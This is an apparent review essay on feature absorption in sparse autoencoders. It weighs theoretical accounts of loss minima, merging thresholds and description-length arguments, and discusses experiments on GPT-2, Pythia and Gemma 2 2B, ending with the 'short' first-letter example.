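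Changing the kind of text had a similar effect. English Wikipedia produced no pairwise violations, but French and German Wikipedia and computer code did. On French and German text, the parents were latents that respond to foreign words inside English, such as "résumé", and they fired almost everywhere, including wherever certain latents for English grammar fired. One of those grammar latents had fired 2,129 times on OpenWebText, 2,115 of those times without its new parent. In Python code, a latent for stray spaces became the parent of a latent for islands and beaches.

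These results fit the theory, but the 14 million passes are weaker evidence than they might seem. A pair of rarely active latents passes if the candidate child fires even once without the parent, at any ordinary strength, so even a strong hierarchy with one exception in hundreds of cases would pass. The SAE also passed at layers 7 and 9, where it was never trained, so a dictionary can pass without being optimised for the data.

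We can learn even less from the test about how common absorption is. Absorption makes a hierarchy pass, so we'd expect a clean result if the SAE had absorbed every hierarchy, but also if GPT-2's features had no strict hierarchies to begin with. The test also probably left out the latents most relevant to the "short" example, because a latent had to fire about 130 times in the sample to meet even the lower cutoff, and a latent for a single ordinary word would seldom fire that often. A more direct test would use a linear probe to identify known parent features, then check what happened to their latents.

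Dorrell's idealised problem also differs from real SAEs. It has no encoder, so the firing strengths can follow any pattern. A standard SAE has to compute them with one linear step and a ReLU, which generally can't produce the best code when decoder directions overlap. The theory covers only the L1 penalty, so it doesn't directly apply to SAEs that limit the number of active latents.

### Is correct recovery the global minimum?

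Tang and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion. Dorrell summarises an earlier version of their paper as showing that only recovery of the true features minimises the loss. On that view, absorption would be a spurious solution. Tang and colleagues still write in the introduction to the May 2026 version that "global minima correspond to correct feature recovery".

A theorem in that version undercuts the statement. It shows that the loss is zero exactly when each feature's direction, fed into the SAE by itself, comes out unchanged. If there are more latents than features, many different dictionaries achieve this. In a four-feature example from the paper, the loss is almost zero, but none of the learned directions matches a true one.

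So the remaining claim is that correct recovery is one way to get a low loss, and even that depends on the features hardly overlapping. The paper's upper limit on the loss of the correct dictionary is n²M² ΣM_d, where n is the number of features, M is the largest cosine between two of them, and M_d is a weight for how often and how strongly feature d occurs alone. An SAE that never fires has a loss of ΣM_d. With 1,000 features, the upper limit is lower than that only if every pair of features has a cosine below 0.001. The claim about absorption is also weaker now, since the current version of the paper calls absorption only a partial minimum.

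Most of the remaining conflict with Dorrell comes from the loss that Tang and colleagues analyse. That loss has no sparsity penalty, so the absorbed and intended dictionaries have equal loss for a strict parent and child of fixed strength, whereas Dorrell's L1 term favours absorption. Their framework also covers SAEs that limit the number of active latents, which can produce absorption too. But the limit has no effect in their analysis because they count only inputs with one feature present.

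That simplification fits hierarchies poorly. A child feature that never occurs without its parent is never the only feature present, so its weight M_d is zero and it contributes nothing to the simplified loss.

The simplification is reasonable when features are extremely sparse and occur independently. The paper requires each of the n features to be present on at most 1/n of inputs, or no more than one feature per input on average. Its bound on the resulting error shrinks with the square of how often features occur, which assumes that two features occur together only by chance. But a child feature always occurs with its parent, so a child present on one input in a thousand occurs with its parent on one input in a thousand, not one in a million. The paper's own benchmark also exceeds the 1/n limit, since it has 1,000 features, each present on 1% of inputs, for an average of ten per input.

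The two papers also define hierarchy differently. Dorrell treats "dog" and "labrador" as two features, each with its own direction. Tang and colleagues treat the breeds as the underlying features, with "dog" present whenever any breed is. In their four-breed example, the ideal is a single "Dog" latent, and absorption gives the border collie its own latent.

However, that ideal is worse than absorption under their own loss. Suppose the four breeds have perpendicular directions and equal weights of 1. One latent can represent only one direction, so the smallest possible error for a group of m breeds is m − 1. A shared "Dog" latent has an error of 3. Giving the border collie its own latent reduces the error to 2, and giving every breed its own latent reduces it to 0. Here, absorption is a step from a general latent towards full splitting, and the loss falls at each step. If training stops at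 absorption, it hasn't reached the minimum, but the minimum is a dictionary with no "Dog" latent.

The theory therefore gives little reason to expect better optimisation to restore the parent latent. Tang and colleagues propose guiding training with known feature directions. Their finding that many dictionaries reconstruct equally well supports this proposal whether or not absorption is a point where training gets stuck.

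### Does the order of learning matter?

*Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction* (ICML 2026) offers an intermediate account. It studies the objective on the whole population of inputs, which excludes problems due to limited data. In its model, features contribute positive amounts along fixed directions. A new latent's possible gain depends on how much of the residual (the part of the activations not yet reconstructed) exceeds the sparsity threshold in that latent's direction. Merging and splitting follow directly from this objective, while absorption arises sequentially, because each latent the SAE selects changes the residual left for the next.

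The "short" example suggests how this might work. Suppose a latent for "short" comes first and takes in the whole activation, including the "starts with S" part. Little of that part then remains in the residual for "short". Firing there wouldn't help a latent that later learns "starts with S", so it learns from the start not to fire on "short". If the S latent comes first, it can cover "short" along with all the other S-words, and a later latent only has to supply the rest.

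For a strict hierarchy, Dorrell's result implies that the second outcome wouldn't last under an L1 penalty, because joint training could still lower the loss by moving the S component into the "short" latent. Order could matter more where the hierarchy has exceptions and both codes are stable. It could also determine which children get their own latents when there aren't enough for all of them. *Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction* attributes differences between random seeds to the same sequential process. If so, two SAEs trained on the same activations could have different exceptions in their "starts with S" latents, and comparing those latents could reveal this.

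The paper also separates recovering a feature's direction from recovering its activation pattern, and shows that neither guarantees the other. For example, an absorbed parent latent can have exactly the right decoder direction but fail to activate on some inputs where the feature is present. The two coincide only under special conditions, one of which is, roughly, that a single feature dominates the inputs that matter for a latent. Tang and colleagues analyse a case close to this, but a child feature that always occurs with its parent doesn't meet the condition.

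## When is it cheaper to merge child features into their parent?

In the cases so far, child latents take over their parent's direction. In the reverse case, child features are merged into their parent. In *HiPACE*, Zhang and colleagues work out how high the sparsity penalty must be for merging to have a lower loss than giving every child its own latent.

### The threshold

Zhang and colleagues model a family of K child features, such as fruits. The children share a direction v of length 1. Each child also has a private residual r_i of length 1, perpendicular to v and to the other residuals. The direction of child i is

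u_i = v + αr_i,

where α sets how much the children differ. Each child occurs independently of the others. When k of them are present, the activation is

x = kv + α × (the sum of their k residuals).

The loss is the squared error plus λ for every active latent, which is an L0 penalty. If each child has a latent, k latents fire and reconstruct x exactly, at a loss of λk. If v is the only latent, it fires at strength k and misses all the residuals. Each missing residual adds α² to the error, so the loss is α²k + λ. Merging is cheaper when α²k + λ < λk, or

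λ > λ_c = α²k/(k − 1).

With three children present and α² = 0.25, merging gives a lower loss than child coding when λ is above 0.375. At λ = 0.4, the loss is 3 × 0.4 = 1.20 with child coding and 0.75 + 0.4 = 1.15 with merging. The threshold for λ is 2α² with two children and falls towards α² as more children occur together.

When only one child is present, there is no threshold at which merging becomes better, because both codes use a single latent and merging adds an error of α². The theorem therefore applies only to activations that contain several siblings at once. Mutually exclusive concepts, such as the identities of the current word, don't qualify, since a token can't be both "short" and "silver". An activation in the middle of a shopping list might qualify, if it still represents the earlier items.

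### What the merged code loses

If three of a family's eight child features are present, there are 56 possible trios, and the merged code represents each of them as three units of v. It still accounts for 92% of the activation's squared length (9 out of 9.75), so someone who checks only reconstruction quality would see little wrong.

In the "short" example, the penalty changed only which latent carried the information, but here a high enough penalty makes it worthwhile to discard information. Anyone who defends absorption as optimal compression therefore has to say whether they mean moving information between latents or discarding it.

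The code that Zhang and colleagues contrast with "parent absorption" is close to absorption in the older sense. Each child latent writes v + αr_i, which includes the parent's direction, and no separate parent latent fires. A dictionary that kept the hierarchy explicit would have one latent for v and one for each residual. It would need k + 1 active latents, for a loss of 1.60 in the example, and its loss would be higher than that of child coding at any positive penalty. The theorem therefore gives the threshold for when to stop coding the children one by one, but the explicit hierarchy does not have the lowest loss on either side of it.

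### Cheaper dictionaries outside the comparison

Zhang and colleagues write that above λ_c "the optimal dictionary contains only a parent atom" (an atom is a decoder direction). The theorem doesn't establish this, because it compares only two named strategies. Several other strategies are possible for the same input, where three of the family's eight children are present, α² = 0.25 and λ = 0.4.

| Dictionary | Latents in total | Latents active | Squared error | Loss |
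|---|---|---|---|---|
| v and one latent per residual | 9 | 4 | 0 | 1.60 |
| One latent per child | 8 | 3 | 0 | 1.20 |
| v alone | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.15 |
| The average of the eight children | 1 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.87 |
| One latent per set of children | 255 | 1 | 0 | 0.40 |

The last row has a latent for every possible combination of children. Its loss is λ, with no error, which is lower than the loss of either of the theorem's strategies whenever two or more children are present. This is the L0 counterpart of the one-latent-per-data-point dictionary that Dorrell derives for unlimited width. Merging can therefore be optimal only if the dictionary is too narrow to have a latent for every combination. That will usually be true for large families, because the number of combinations doubles with each extra child.

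In small families, trained SAEs do sometimes learn the combinations. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* used two pairs of features, such as two colours and two shapes. One feature from each pair was active in every input, so there were four features and four combinations. The SAEs mostly learned the combinations, whatever the learning rate and penalty weight. When three-quarters of the inputs contained only one feature, the SAEs recovered the true features more often, but still not reliably. The post predicts that SAEs will learn the individual features in larger sets, where each combination becomes rare.

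The average of the children is a better single latent than v, as its row in the table shows. It is v plus a small amount of every residual. Using it reduces the error from α²k to α²k(1 − k/K), because some of the residuals it adds are present. The threshold falls by the same factor, from 0.375 to 0.234 in the example. This fits Dorrell's result in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* that an optimal parent latent takes in some of the direction of any child the dictionary leaves out. The improvement over v is small when the family is much larger than the number of children present.

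Zhang and colleagues give the same lower threshold for the Archetypal SAE, whose decoder directions must be weighted averages of training examples. They reach it by a heuristic argument about how that restriction blurs the child latents. In an ordinary SAE, the same threshold follows from choosing the shared direction well. They also expect a lower threshold, α², in Matryoshka SAEs whose smallest nested level learns v.

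The perpendicular residuals are also an idealisation. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) studied how word vectors reflect the "is a kind of" relations in WordNet, a lexical database, and found that the main directions of variation separate broad branches first, such as plants from animals, and then finer ones, such as birds from fish. The vectors that Gemma 2B uses to score possible next tokens show the same pattern, which they attribute to how often words occur near each other. On their account, the refinements are only approximately perpendicular to the parent.

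A direction that separates birds from fish has opposite signs for the two. If residuals behave like this, they partly cancel when both siblings are present, and merging leaves less error than α²k, which would lower the threshold further. However, Nava and Wyart examined one vector per word, while people usually train SAEs on activations that mix a word with its context.

### Mixed dictionaries and three meanings of "absorption"

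Zhang and colleagues also consider a dictionary with v and latents for some of the residuals. If v and m − 1 residual latents fire, the error is α²(k − m + 1) and the penalty is λm. With three children present and one residual latent firing, the loss at λ = 0.4 is 0.50 + 0.80 = 1.30, which is worse than merging or child coding alone. The mixed code beats merging only if λ is below 0.25, and it beats child coding only if λ is above 0.50. In general, no value of λ lets it beat both.

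Mixed dictionaries matter more for TopK SAEs, which allow a fixed number of active latents and don't penalize their use. If a TopK SAE has learned v, it can use its remaining slots for residuals, so we can't infer from the presence of a parent latent that the children have disappeared. Zhang and colleagues therefore distinguish three things that people have called absorption.

| Notion | Question about the SAE | Does the theorem predict it? |
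|---|---|---|
| Structural | Does the dictionary contain a latent aligned with the parent? | Yes |
| Per-sample firing | Does a child latent fire on an input with k children present? | No, because mixed dictionaries are possible |
| Subset skipping | Does a latent fire on every case of its concept, or skip some? | No |

The distinction is useful because results about different notions can seem to contradict each other. But the structural question is less strict than the theorem. The answer would also be "yes" for a dictionary with a parent latent and a full set of child latents, even though it has merged nothing. Detecting merging requires checking that the child latents are missing.

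The entry for subset skipping also needs a correction. Zhang and colleagues ask whether a child latent skips cases, and they link the skipping to hedging under an L1 penalty. In *A is for Absorption*, the parent latent skips cases. This isn't specific to L1, because Chanin and colleagues found it in both L1 and TopK SAEs, and most of the SAEs they tested were JumpReLU.

A tight limit on active latents can also make latents mix correlated features, which differs from all of these strategies. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, built artificial data from five features, with two present on average. They started an SAE at the correct dictionary and allowed it an average of 1.8 active latents, and training moved it away from that dictionary. One feature was positively correlated with the other four, and the latents for those four each took in some of it. When the correlation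 was negative, they took in a negative amount.

The SAE learns the incorrect dictionary because it reconstructs better under the limit. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso ran a larger test with 50 features, 11 of them present on average, and allowed only five active latents. The trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, against 4.88 for a dictionary of the true features. They also prove, for two features and one permitted latent, that the best dictionary mixes the two features if they sometimes occur together. Under such limits, an SAE may learn neither a clean parent nor clean children.

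The fruit example shows a milder version. If only two latents can fire on an input containing an apple, a banana and a pear, a child dictionary can fire "apple" and "banana" at 1.44 each. The error is 0.36, compared with 0.50 for v plus one residual and 0.75 for v alone. However, this code omits the pear and overstates the apple and banana.

### Tests on artificial data

Zhang and colleagues first checked the threshold on 30 combinations of family size and α², with 20,000 samples for each. Every child had a 30% chance of being present. For each sample with at least two children, they compared the costs of merging and child coding, then recorded the penalty at which merging became cheaper on at least half of these samples. The prediction used the most common number of children in place of k. Across the 30 combinations, it differed from the recorded value by a median of 2.6% and a maximum of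 5.3%.

This test evaluates the same two formulas that define the threshold, so its results must agree with the threshold on any single sample. It shows that one typical value of k can stand in for the whole range of values. The test involves no SAE training, so it leaves open whether training produces merged dictionaries.

A second test trained TopK SAEs on 16 combinations. In 12 of them, the switch between the two kinds of dictionary came within one active latent of the predicted limit. The four failures were all in families of 16, the largest size tested, where the SAEs kept a parent latent alongside residual latents. The mixed strategy could explain these failures, but then the theorem doesn't predict what happens in exactly the families where child coding uses the most latents. TopK also has no λ, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a penalty per latent isn't equivalent to a fixed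 limit.

### Tests on a language model

The tests on a real model used Pythia-160m, a small language model, and TopK SAEs that EleutherAI released for it. Zhang and colleagues took families of nouns from WordNet and estimated two quantities for each family.

The first was a stand-in for the threshold, α²K/(K − 1), with α² estimated from the variation among the children's activations after removing the shared direction. This formula uses K, the size of the family, in place of the theorem's k, the number of children present. The second was a gap score, which is the similarity of the family's parent direction to directions in the SAE's dictionary, minus the average similarity for the children. If the theory applies, families with a higher threshold should be less merged and have a smaller gap, so the two measures should be negatively correlated.

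They used 50 families to choose how to compute the parent direction, then applied that method unchanged to new families. On the new families, the rank correlation, after controlling for family size, was −0.605 at layer 6 (75 families) and −0.914 at layer 11 (41 families), compared with −0.681 and −0.933 on the original 50. The relation was weaker at layer 9 and absent at layer 3. When they replaced the true children with words from other families, none of 500 random draws matched either main result.

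This is good evidence of a stable relation between how much the members of a family differ and how the dictionary represents them, but much weaker evidence for the threshold. With family size held fixed, K/(K − 1) is constant, so the ranking depends only on α². The same correlation would support any theory in which α² matters.

The gap could also fall without any merging. Suppose an SAE has one latent per child and none for the parent, and the score is the cosine with the closest latent. Every child then scores 1, and the parent scores 1/√(1 + α²), which is 0.89 at α² = 0.25 and 0.71 at α² = 1. The gap falls from −0.11 to −0.29 as the children become more distinct, so the correlation is negative even though the SAE has merged nothing. If the SAE had merged every family into v, the scores would swap and the correlation would be positive. The random-sibling control doesn't clearly rule this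 out, since groups of unrelated words may all differ by similar amounts and so show little correlation.

Before measuring anything, Zhang and colleagues registered a different test from the gap score. They gave the model prompts that each contained a single child and noted which latent fired most strongly on each. A family's score was the share of its prompts on which the most common of these latents fired most strongly. They predicted that this score would have a correlation of −0.6 or lower with the estimated threshold. The correlation was +0.41, with a 95% interval from +0.13 to +0.62.

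The paper attributes the positive sign to family size. In a small family, each latent has a better chance of winning often, and K/(K − 1) is also larger, so both quantities rise together. Subtracting a chance rate of 1/K left correlations near zero, which removes the evidence against the theory's direction but doesn't provide evidence for it. A further test on a different part of the network gave correlations of +0.12 for Pythia-160m and +0.49 for the larger Pythia-410m. The paper is inconsistent about whether family size explains these correlations. One passage says that controlling for it changed them by at most 0.05, while another says that it brought them close to zero.

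Zhang and colleagues report the failure but do not settle whether the measure or the theory was at fault. The prompts were a poor match for the theorem, because merging never shortens the code when only one child is present. They developed the gap score after seeing this result. The new families were a fair test of the score as a measure, but they couldn't reverse the failure of the original prediction.

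To vary k directly, they summed stored activations for one to four children and passed the sums through the SAE. Activity along the parent direction rose with the number of children (rank correlation 0.963 at layer 6). A sum of k children contains about k copies of whatever they share, so we'd expect this increase from most dictionaries that preserve the shared direction, whether or not they merge child features into their parent.

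They also tried to rule out hedging by pointing out that the latents that most often won in each family had encoder and decoder directions with a median cosine of 0.94. But Chanin and colleagues found in the hedging paper that hedging distorts the encoder and decoder alike, so the two can stay aligned while both are wrong. A high cosine is evidence against a child absorbing the parent, but it is little evidence against hedging. A latent that averages the children would also look like hedging.

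Finally, Zhang and colleagues added family directions to the model's activations at layer 6 and measured the effect on its preference for the parent word. Adding the parent direction raised the median score margin by 0.0523, and reversing it lowered the margin by 0.0474. Random directions had almost no effect, so the model's output does respond to something in these directions. But adding a child direction raised the margin by the same amount as adding the parent direction. Some similarity is unsurprising because a child direction contains the shared direction, and the experiment can't separate the parent's contribution from the child's. Testing whether a sparsity penalty merges concepts in a language model would require training SAEs on the same activations at different penalties and checking when their latents stop distinguishing an apple from a pear.

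## Is the sparsest code also the shortest description?

Absorption reduces the number of active latents without changing the reconstruction, but to count as compression it must also save bits. It does so only if we encode each latent independently of the others. A code that uses the link between parent and child latents is the same length with or without absorption. The calculations in this section are this report's own unless a source is named.

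### Counting an SAE's bits

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat an SAE as a way of sending activations to someone else. The sender transmits the decoder once and then the latents' firing strengths for every input, and the receiver uses them to rebuild the activations approximately. The description length is the total number of bits sent:

description length = bits for the latents' values + bits for the decoder.

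The first term grows with the number of inputs and the second doesn't, so they ignore the second when there is a lot of data. Among SAEs whose error is below some tolerance, they prefer the one with the shortest description. This is the minimum description length principle, a formal version of Occam's razor.

A powerful nonlinear autoencoder might compress activations further, but each of its values might mean something only in combination with the others. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore also require "independent additivity", meaning that the explanation of several active latents together is roughly the sum of their separate explanations. They require this because a dictionary with D latents has about D² pairs and many more combinations of three or more, too many for anyone to keep in mind. An ordinary SAE decoder meets the requirement because each latent adds its own direction regardless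 of which others are active.

The requirement also affects how they count bits. As the longer forum version of *Interpretability as Compression* explains, the description length of a set of latents should be the sum of their individual lengths. If a latent is on with probability p and otherwise off, the best code for it uses on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits per input, which is the latent's entropy. A latent that fires on half of all inputs costs 1 bit per input, and one that fires on 5% costs 0.29. For latents whose strength varies, they round the strengths and calculate the entropy of the rounded values.

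If we don't know how often each latent fires, a rough upper limit on the description length per token is L0 × (B + log₂ D), where B is the number of bits for a firing strength and log₂ D is the number needed to say which of the D latents fired. Ayonrinde and colleagues apply this to a GPT-2 SAE with 25,000 latents, of which 65 are active on average. With 7 bits per strength, it needs 1,405 bits per token. Sending all 768 entries of the activation at the same precision would take 5,376 bits but would be more accurate, since the SAE explains only 93% of the variance.

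They also consider an extreme SAE with one latent for every possible text of 128 tokens, and calculate that it needs 13,993 bits per token. This figure seems to be a mistake. In a comment on the forum version, one of the authors explains that they multiplied the 1,999 bits for naming the latent by 7, but their formula adds the 7, which gives 2,006. That is still more than 1,405, but a dictionary that only had to memorise a billion training activations would need just 30 bits to name a latent and 7 for its strength. Most of the bits would go to the decoder, because storing each activation takes 5,376 bits, as many as sending it directly. So we have to count the decoder's bits if the dictionary grows with the data, as it does in the unlimited dictionary that Dorrell derives.

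### When fewer active latents cost more bits

Even with a small dictionary, the sparsest code may not be the shortest. The SAE trained by chanind and Till combined two independent features, each present on 20% of inputs. With one latent per feature, an average of 0.40 latents are active, and encoding which ones are active takes 2 × H(0.20) ≈ 1.44 bits per input. If we add a latent for the combination and turn off the other two when it fires, the average falls to 0.36, but the encoding grows to 2 × H(0.16) + H(0.04) ≈ 1.51 bits.

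Ayonrinde and colleagues analyse this kind of case in general and find that the combined latent always lowers L0, but shortens the description only if the features are correlated strongly enough. A sparsity penalty rewards any combination that occurs, whereas an entropy-based count also includes the bits needed to encode the extra latent on inputs where it is inactive.

They tested the approach on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. They trained SAEs of different widths and sparsities to roughly the same reconstruction error, rounded each non-zero firing strength to about 5 bits, and compared description lengths. The widest and sparsest SAEs learned latents that looked like whole digits from the data, and specifying which latents were active took many bits. The narrowest and densest learned small fragments, and most of their description length came from encoding firing strengths. The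 shortest description came from an SAE in between, whose latents looked like pen strokes that several digits could share.

This experiment shows that minimising L0 and minimising bits can select different dictionaries, and the strokes do seem more useful than memorised digits. But it provides little evidence about absorption because it had no known parent and child features. The method also only selects among SAEs already trained for sparsity.

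### A parent and child in bits

Suppose a parent feature is present on 25% of inputs and its child on a fifth of those, or 5% overall, the rates Chanin and colleagues used in their hedging paper. If both features have fixed strengths, we only need to send whether each latent is on.

| Latents | Average number active | Bits if coded independently | Bits if coded together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate parent and child | 0.30 | 1.098 | 0.992 |
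| Absorbed | 0.25 | 1.008 | 0.992 |

If we code separate latents independently, the code length is H(0.25) + H(0.05) ≈ 1.098 bits per input. With absorption, the parent latent fires only on the 20% of inputs where the parent occurs alone, so the code length is H(0.20) + H(0.05) ≈ 1.008 bits. Absorption therefore saves 0.09 bits, or about 8%.

However, the separate latents can be coded more efficiently. The sender can say whether the parent is on, and say whether the child is on only when the parent is. This takes H(0.25) + 0.25 × H(0.20) ≈ 0.992 bits, which is less than the absorbed latents need when coded independently. It also equals the entropy of the data, which has three kinds of input (75% with neither feature, 20% with the parent alone and 5% with both), so no lossless code can use fewer bits on average.

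The absorbed latents can reach the same limit. The sender transmits whether the absorbing latent is on, and transmits the parent latent's state only if it is off. This takes H(0.05) + 0.95 × H(0.20/0.95) bits, which is again 0.992. Once the code accounts for dependence between latents, the two dictionaries must have the same description length, because each kind of input produces one firing pattern in each dictionary and we can translate between the patterns without loss.

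The excess above 0.992 bits is the mutual information between the two latents, the part of the message that the receiver could have inferred. It is 0.106 bits for the separate latents and 0.017 bits for the absorbed ones. Absorption therefore removes most of the redundancy, but it does so by changing what the latents mean. A joint code removes all of the redundancy without changing their meanings.

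The rough formula exaggerates the benefit of absorption much more. With the GPT-2 figures, each active latent takes about 21.6 bits to encode, so removing one from 5% of inputs appears to save 1.08 bits per input, twelve times the saving we get from the entropies. The formula counts the full 21.6 bits for the parent latent even when the child already implies that the parent is present.

Absorption can also make an independent code longer. If the parent is present on 70% of inputs and the child on 10%, absorption makes the parent latent fire on 60% instead, which is harder to predict. The code gets 0.09 bits longer even though fewer latents are active. This can happen only when the parent is present on more than half of inputs, so it probably matters for few features in a language model.

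Ayonrinde and colleagues discuss a similar example with animals and birds. Their "conventional SAE" has one latent for birds and another for all other animals, which is the absorbed solution. They compare it with a tree, where the sender mentions "bird" only after "animal", and find that the tree always needs fewer bits despite having more active latents. (Their formula for its L0 adds the probability of a bird given an animal, where it should add the overall probability of a bird.)

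But this comparison changes both the latents and the coding method. If we also code the absorbed pair together, the tree's advantage disappears. The example is a good argument for using the dependence between latents, as *Tree SAE* (2026) does by training parents to be active with their children, but it doesn't show that a dictionary with a complete parent latent is more compact.

The tie also depends on a strict hierarchy, because absorbed on-off latents can't indicate when the child occurs without its parent. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* suggests that such exceptions are common among absorbing latents.

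### Does reading latents one at a time justify independent coding?

A defender of absorption could reply that a joint code is irrelevant because people don't read latents jointly. They usually look at the inputs on which one latent fires most strongly, without controlling for other latents. If so, perhaps we should count the bits for each latent separately, and then absorption does save bits.

Ayonrinde and colleagues don't require this. They accept trees as independently additive because someone can understand each tree by itself, so they allow a code to use a child's dependence on its parent. Under that rule, the separate latents take 0.992 bits. The absorbed latents still take 1.008, because one latent firing only if the other is silent isn't a parent-child link in their sense. Keeping the parent latent complete therefore gives a slightly shorter code, but only because of which dependencies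 the rule permits. The data can be compressed equally far either way.

A bigger problem is that independent coding measures how many bits it takes to send the latents, not how much a person learns from reading one. If the latents are separate, someone who reads only the parent latent learns with certainty whether the parent feature is present, which is H(0.25) ≈ 0.811 bits of information. With absorption, the parent feature is present on one in 16 of the inputs where its latent is inactive, so reading that latent provides only 0.541 bits, about two-thirds as much. To get the rest, the person also has to check the absorbing latent, which reading latents one at a time was supposed to avoid.

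Even if a label listed the exceptions, we still couldn't tell from an inactive latent whether the current word starts with S. If it matters that we can read latents one at a time, that counts in favour of separate latents, even though that pair takes more bits under an independent code.

### What newer work counts as the rate

Rate-distortion theory studies how much information a code must send (the rate) to keep its error (the distortion) below a given level. Several recent papers apply it to SAEs but often measure the rate by sparsity instead of bits. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), for example, uses the sum of firing strengths.

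Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, use L0 and add a third quantity, polysemanticity, which is how far the latents mix different features. They prove that demanding purer latents can never improve the best possible rate or distortion. This follows directly from the definitions, since a stricter demand leaves fewer SAEs to choose from. In a simplified model with perpendicular on-off features, they also show that if every latent represents a single feature,

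rate + distortion = average number of features present.

For our parent and child, the right-hand side is 0.30. Absorption achieves a rate of 0.25 with no distortion, so by this measure purity requires 0.05 more active latents per input. If we measure the rate in bits and code the latents together, both dictionaries have a rate of 0.992 with no distortion, so purity doesn't increase the rate. Mencattini and colleagues conclude that reducing polysemanticity without increasing rate or distortion requires changing the training data, "not the architecture or the optimizer". The example shows that this conclusion depends on using L0 as the rate.

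The same choice seems to affect their claim that co-occurrence matters and correlation doesn't. They are right that an L0 limit can favour mixing two features that coincide only by chance. But for the two independent features above, a combined latent reduced the number of active latents and required more bits. Correlation matters when we count bits, because uncorrelated features have no redundancy for a joint code to remove.

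Mencattini and colleagues also checked whether existing measures of SAE quality follow their trade-off, using published results from the benchmark SAEBench. They compared pairs in which one SAE had lower L0 and lower error, or was lower on one and tied on the other, and predicted that this SAE would be more polysemantic. SAEBench's absorption score contradicted the prediction in 48% of pairs for TopK SAEs, close to the 50% expected by chance, and in 77% for ReLU SAEs. I don't think this discredits the score, because the theorem concerns the best possible SAE within given limits. Trained SAEs may fall short of the best by different amounts, so even a perfect measure could fail the test on individual pairs.

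*On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) adds a penalty to its objective for each dictionary element in use, based on that element's largest strength. The paper interprets this as a penalty for introducing a new unit into the description. It would discourage memorisation but do little to discourage absorption in our example, where both dictionaries have two latents.

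Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, count the bits needed to specify which units are active, their values, the remaining error and a share of the dictionary. They compare ordinary SAEs with dictionaries whose units are blocks of several directions, so that one label can cover a whole block. Naming 64 active latents out of 32,768 takes about 664 bits, while naming 16 four-direction blocks out of 8,192 takes about 164. On activations from the vision model DINOv3, the blocks gave shorter descriptions than ordinary SAEs at every width and sparsity shown, and the best blocks had two to four directions.

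They had to choose how much error to allow, since this can change a comparison in bits. They made the activations less precise until performance on other tasks got worse. Image classification worked well when about 80% of the variance was kept, while depth estimation needed about 90%. A similar choice of tolerance would determine whether it matters that an absorbing latent doesn't convey its parent's exact strength.

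Fel and colleagues' results don't show whether blocks reduce absorption. Their formula assigns the same description length to any combination of a given number of blocks, so the description is no shorter when a feature in one block always accompanies a feature in another. A parent and its children could share a block, but they didn't test for this.

They also derive a result that helps explain why sparsity penalties handle hierarchies badly. Suppose blocks switch on independently, all with the same probability, and an active block is equally likely to take any position within a fixed range. For a given dictionary, the most probable code then minimises squared error plus a constant penalty for each active block. With one direction per block, that penalty is L0. An L0 penalty is therefore the natural choice if features occur independently, but a child that never occurs without its parent breaks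 that assumption. Absorption makes the latents closer to independent, which is why it looks efficient under a model that ignores the relationship between parent and child.

### A short description of what?

All of these measures describe activations. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) point out that we ultimately want a short account of the computation that produces and uses those activations. Their method splits a model's weights into simple components and looks for the few that each input needs. They applied it to a language model with 67 million parameters.

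Bushnaq and colleagues illustrate the danger of short descriptions with a made-up decomposition that has a separate component for every training input. Each component exactly reproduces the model's output on its own input, so only one is ever active. This is a lookup table, which someone could build without examining the model's internals. To exclude it, they require that removing any combination of the components an input doesn't need leaves the output roughly unchanged. They acknowledge that the length of a description of the weights is also only a proxy, and that they have no general measure of how simple a computation is.

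Suppose a later layer uses the first letter of a word to help spell it. With a complete "starts with S" latent, we can describe this step with one connection from that latent. If 20 other latents have absorbed the feature, we need 21 connections, even if the absorbed code for the activations is at least as short as the original. But if the later layer uses the word "short" as a whole and not its spelling, we may need only the connection from the absorbing latent. To decide which dictionary gives the shorter description of the model, we would need to know which directions its later layers read.

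## Is the absorbed information still there in language models?

With artificial data, we know which features each input contains, so we can check whether absorption loses any of them, but with a language model we have to test this indirectly. Chanin and colleagues did so for the word "short" in Gemma 2 2B and found that another latent supplies the missing first-letter information in a form the model uses. It is harder to say how often this happens, because the usual metrics count a latent's failure to fire as absorption only if some other latent compensates for it.

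### The word "short"

Chanin and colleagues used a spelling task. The prompt shows the first letters of a few words, such as T for "tartan" and M for "mirth", and the model must then give the first letter of a new word. Gemma 2 2B does this well for tokens of any length. Chanin and colleagues trained linear probes on activations at the new word's position, using 80% of the eligible tokens, and ran their tests on the other 20%. They scored the model's answer by subtracting the average logit of the 25 wrong letters from the logit of the correct letter (the model's raw score for it as the next token).

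The layer 3 SAE in this example has about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59. Its latent 6510 identifies S-words with an F1 of 0.81, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of a latent's firings that are correct with the share of true cases it detects. On "short", latent 6510 does not fire, but latent 1085 does.

The decoder direction of latent 1085 has a cosine of 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of the value for latent 6510. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly on "short" as latent 6510 does on other S-words, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction to the activation. That component makes up only 1.4% (0.12²) of the squared length of latent 1085's contribution, which helps explain why people wouldn't label it a spelling latent.

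Chanin and colleagues tested whether the model uses this component by ablating one latent at a time, or setting it to zero, and measuring how far the score fell. Ablating latent 1085 lowered the score by more than 6, while ablating any other latent changed it by well under 0.5. Because logits are logarithmic, a drop of 6 divides the odds of S against a typical wrong letter by about 400.

This could have happened because the model had lost the information about which word to spell. To check this, they repeated the ablation on only the part of latent 1085's output that is perpendicular to the probe direction. This removed most of the latent's information about "short" but kept the S component, and it had no significant effect on the answer.

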